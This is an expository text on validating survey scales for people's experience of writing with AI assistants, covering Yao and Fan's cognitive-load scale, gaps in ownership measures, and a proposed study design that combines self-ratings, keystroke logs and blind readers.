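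Political scientists have a method for comparing groups with different standards. Gary King and colleagues (2004) asked respondents to rate themselves and short descriptions of other people. If two groups rated the same description differently, their standards differed. Co-writing researchers could use recordings instead of descriptions. CoAuthor's public logs capture every keystroke, so new participants could watch a replay of a 2022 session and rate the assistant in it. If they rated it 2 and people in an earlier study had rated the same replay 5, researchers would know that standards had risen and roughly by how much. Asking people to choose between two current systems avoids the problem of changing standards, but can't show progress over several years.

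### How researchers validate a scale

Validation starts with more candidate statements than the finished scale will need. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) lists the main steps as writing the statements carefully, having experts review them, getting feedback from the intended respondents and running statistical tests. Yao and Fan's 2025 scale is an example of this process.

The survey began with 48 items drawn from theories of writing and earlier research. Interviews with 12 learners who had just written with AI led to changes in the wording. After six experts rated the items for relevance and clarity, 35 remained. Then 241 students at a Chinese university wrote an argumentative essay with the chatbot DeepSeek and rated how much mental effort each activity had taken.

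Exploratory factor analysis finds groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together, without researchers specifying the groups in advance. Each item has a loading on each factor, which shows how closely it follows that group. Yao and Fan dropped items that fitted no group well or fitted two. The remaining 18 items formed four factors: managing prompts, evaluating the AI's output, blending it with one's own text, and the core work of planning and wording.

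A pattern found in one sample may be a fluke, so the researchers tested it on 305 students at another university. The four-factor model fitted well in a confirmatory factor analysis.

They also tested whether the factors were separate. One such test is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio:

ratio = average correlation between items of different factors / √(average correlation within factor 1 × average correlation within factor 2)

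A ratio near 1 means that items from different factors correlate as strongly as items from the same factor, so there is no reason to treat the factors as separate. The highest ratio was 0.81, for evaluating the AI's output and blending it in. This is just under the common limit of 0.85, so the factors narrowly pass the test. Going by the published alphas, items within each of these two factors correlate at roughly 0.65, so items from one correlate with items from the other at roughly 0.53.

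The last step checked whether scores mean the same thing in different groups. Researchers first fit the same factors in both groups, then require the loadings to be equal, and finally require people with the same underlying level of effort to give the same ratings. If the fit barely worsens at each step, they can compare the groups' averages. The scale passed for men and women and for the two universities. Researchers would need to run the same test on people who accept single sentences and people who delegate whole reports before using any scale to compare those two groups.

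A scale can pass every test and still cover less than intended. Of the original 48 items, 23 were about traditional writing and 25 were about dealing with the AI. The final scale has 4 of the writing items and 14 of the AI items, so its total mostly reflects the effort of dealing with the AI. The dropped items include "Come up with initial ideas on your own," which many writers would consider the hardest part of writing.

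Yao and Fan also compared their scale only with other self-ratings. To protect students' privacy, they kept no chat logs, so they couldn't check whether students who reported putting more effort into prompts had sent more prompts.

Attig and colleagues' teaming scale was reliable as a whole, but the three-item part about the respondent's own support for the partner had alphas of only 0.37 to 0.50 in the card game. An alpha of 0.37 implies an average correlation between the items of about 0.16, which is too low to report that part on its own.

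### What the new scales leave out

The largest gap is in measuring felt ownership of a co-written text. Ownership scales exist for other settings. *The New Social Image* (2026) used nine items adapted from a 2009 workplace questionnaire by James Avey and colleagues, with an alpha of 0.89, but its participants were rating videos about AI at work. Tong (2026), in *Beyond prompt engineering*, surveyed 355 students who had composed music with AI and then refined it. That is closer to co-writing, but Tong left out control as a route to ownership, arguing that the software does most of the composing. Control may matter a great deal for a writer who rejects half the suggestions.

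The options for measuring agency are not much better. *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control* (2026) offers scales for autonomous technologies in general. Researchers could borrow their wording but would need to test it with writers.

For understanding, *Perceived System Predictability* mentions a validated scale of whether people feel that they and an AI share an understanding. That is a broader question than whether a suggestion matched what the writer meant. *AI Personalization Paradox* found few validated scales for how well AI text fits a writer's own ideas, so its researchers wrote one.

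Scales with "creativity" in the title can be about the person's creativity or the AI's. Mok, Chuang and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Creativity*, developed 16 items with 322 university students in Taiwan to measure a person's creative potential when working with AI. *Perception of AI Creativity* is about AI's own creativity, so it is closer to what CoAuthor measured. Yao and Fan (2026), in *Self-efficacy in AI-assisted L2 academic writing*, validated an 11-item scale with 680 students, but it measures writers' confidence rather than their opinion of the assistant.

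Measures of competence and reuse can draw on older scales from social psychology and research on technology acceptance. Researchers still need to check these measures against how well an assistant does particular writing tasks and whether people keep using it.

### A study that combines ratings, logs and blind readers

Suppose researchers want to know whether people feel more ownership of a letter when an assistant asks questions before drafting than when it drafts at once, and whether the letters are as good. They recruit 120 adults who each have three real letters to write, such as a complaint or a request for a refund, so that participants have a reason to care about the result.

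| Stage | What happens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before writing | Each person states the aim of each letter in a sentence, then rates a replay of an old session | Gives readers an aim to judge against, and later studies a fixed point of comparison |
| First letter | Everyone writes alone | Shows each person's skill and rating habits |
| Second and third letters | People use "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" in random order | Balances practice and tiredness |
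| After each letter | Everyone answers the same questions about "the letter you just wrote" | Avoids hinting at the AI's role |
| At the end | People choose A, B or neither for their next letter, and guess what the study was about | Allows for dislike of both, and shows who guessed the purpose |
| Next eight weeks | Both assistants stay available | Compares stated with actual reuse |

A computer randomly assigns which letter each person writes at each stage. Both assistants use the same model and interface, and the staff who run the sessions have no stake in either assistant.

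As suggested earlier, the ratings keep a short, three-item ownership score separate from single items on control, knowledge of the text, ideas and wording. *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* similarly recommends measuring control, knowledge and self-investment separately from ownership, and adding prompt histories and revision logs. Two more items cover whether the assistant understood the writer's aim and matched their style. Writers also report whose name they would put on the letter and whether they would mention the AI. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) argues for recording claims of authorship as well as ownership because the two seem to be independent.

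Three ownership items are worth the extra time because the study depends on each writer's change from one assistant to the other, and a change contains the errors of both ratings. If the two ratings are equally reliable and equally variable,

reliability of the change = (reliability − c) / (1 − c)

where c is the correlation between the two ratings. Suppose people's true feelings about their two letters correlate at 0.6. With a single item of reliability 0.6, c is 0.36 and the change has a reliability of only 0.38. With three such items, the score's reliability is 0.82, c is 0.49 and the change has a reliability of 0.64.

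Logging software traces every word of the final letter to the writer or the model. Two people who don't know the ratings also mark where each main point first appeared, since a writer may supply all the arguments by answering the assistant's questions but type none of the letter's sentences. Participants agree in advance to have their chats stored, and the researchers remove names and addresses.

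Six people who deal with such letters at work read all 360 in random order, without knowing how each was written, and rate each letter's quality and how well it serves the stated aim. If one reader has a reliability of 0.4, the average of six has a reliability of 6 × 0.4 / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 0.80. This takes 2,160 readings, or about 72 hours at two minutes each, and is probably the most expensive part of the study. A language model could score the letters too, but its scores should be kept separate from the readers' ratings. *Who Owns the Text?* averaged GPT-4o's ratings with those of two people.

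Before collecting data, the researchers name the three-item ownership score as the main outcome. Comparing each writer with themselves gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations of the change scores. Comparing just the first AI sessions, with 60 people per assistant, reliably detects only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

The researchers can then test whether the same person feels more ownership of the letter in which they typed more of the words, which CoAuthor could not do. The result would still be a correlation, because the study randomises the assistant, not the amount of typing.

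Suppose writers report half a point more ownership with the assistant that asks questions, but they typed the same share of the text with both assistants and blind readers rate the letters equally. The writer's share of the wording can't explain the gain, so the researchers would next check whether more of the main points came from the writer. If the gain appears only among people who had already used the other assistant, it more likely comes from the contrast with that assistant.
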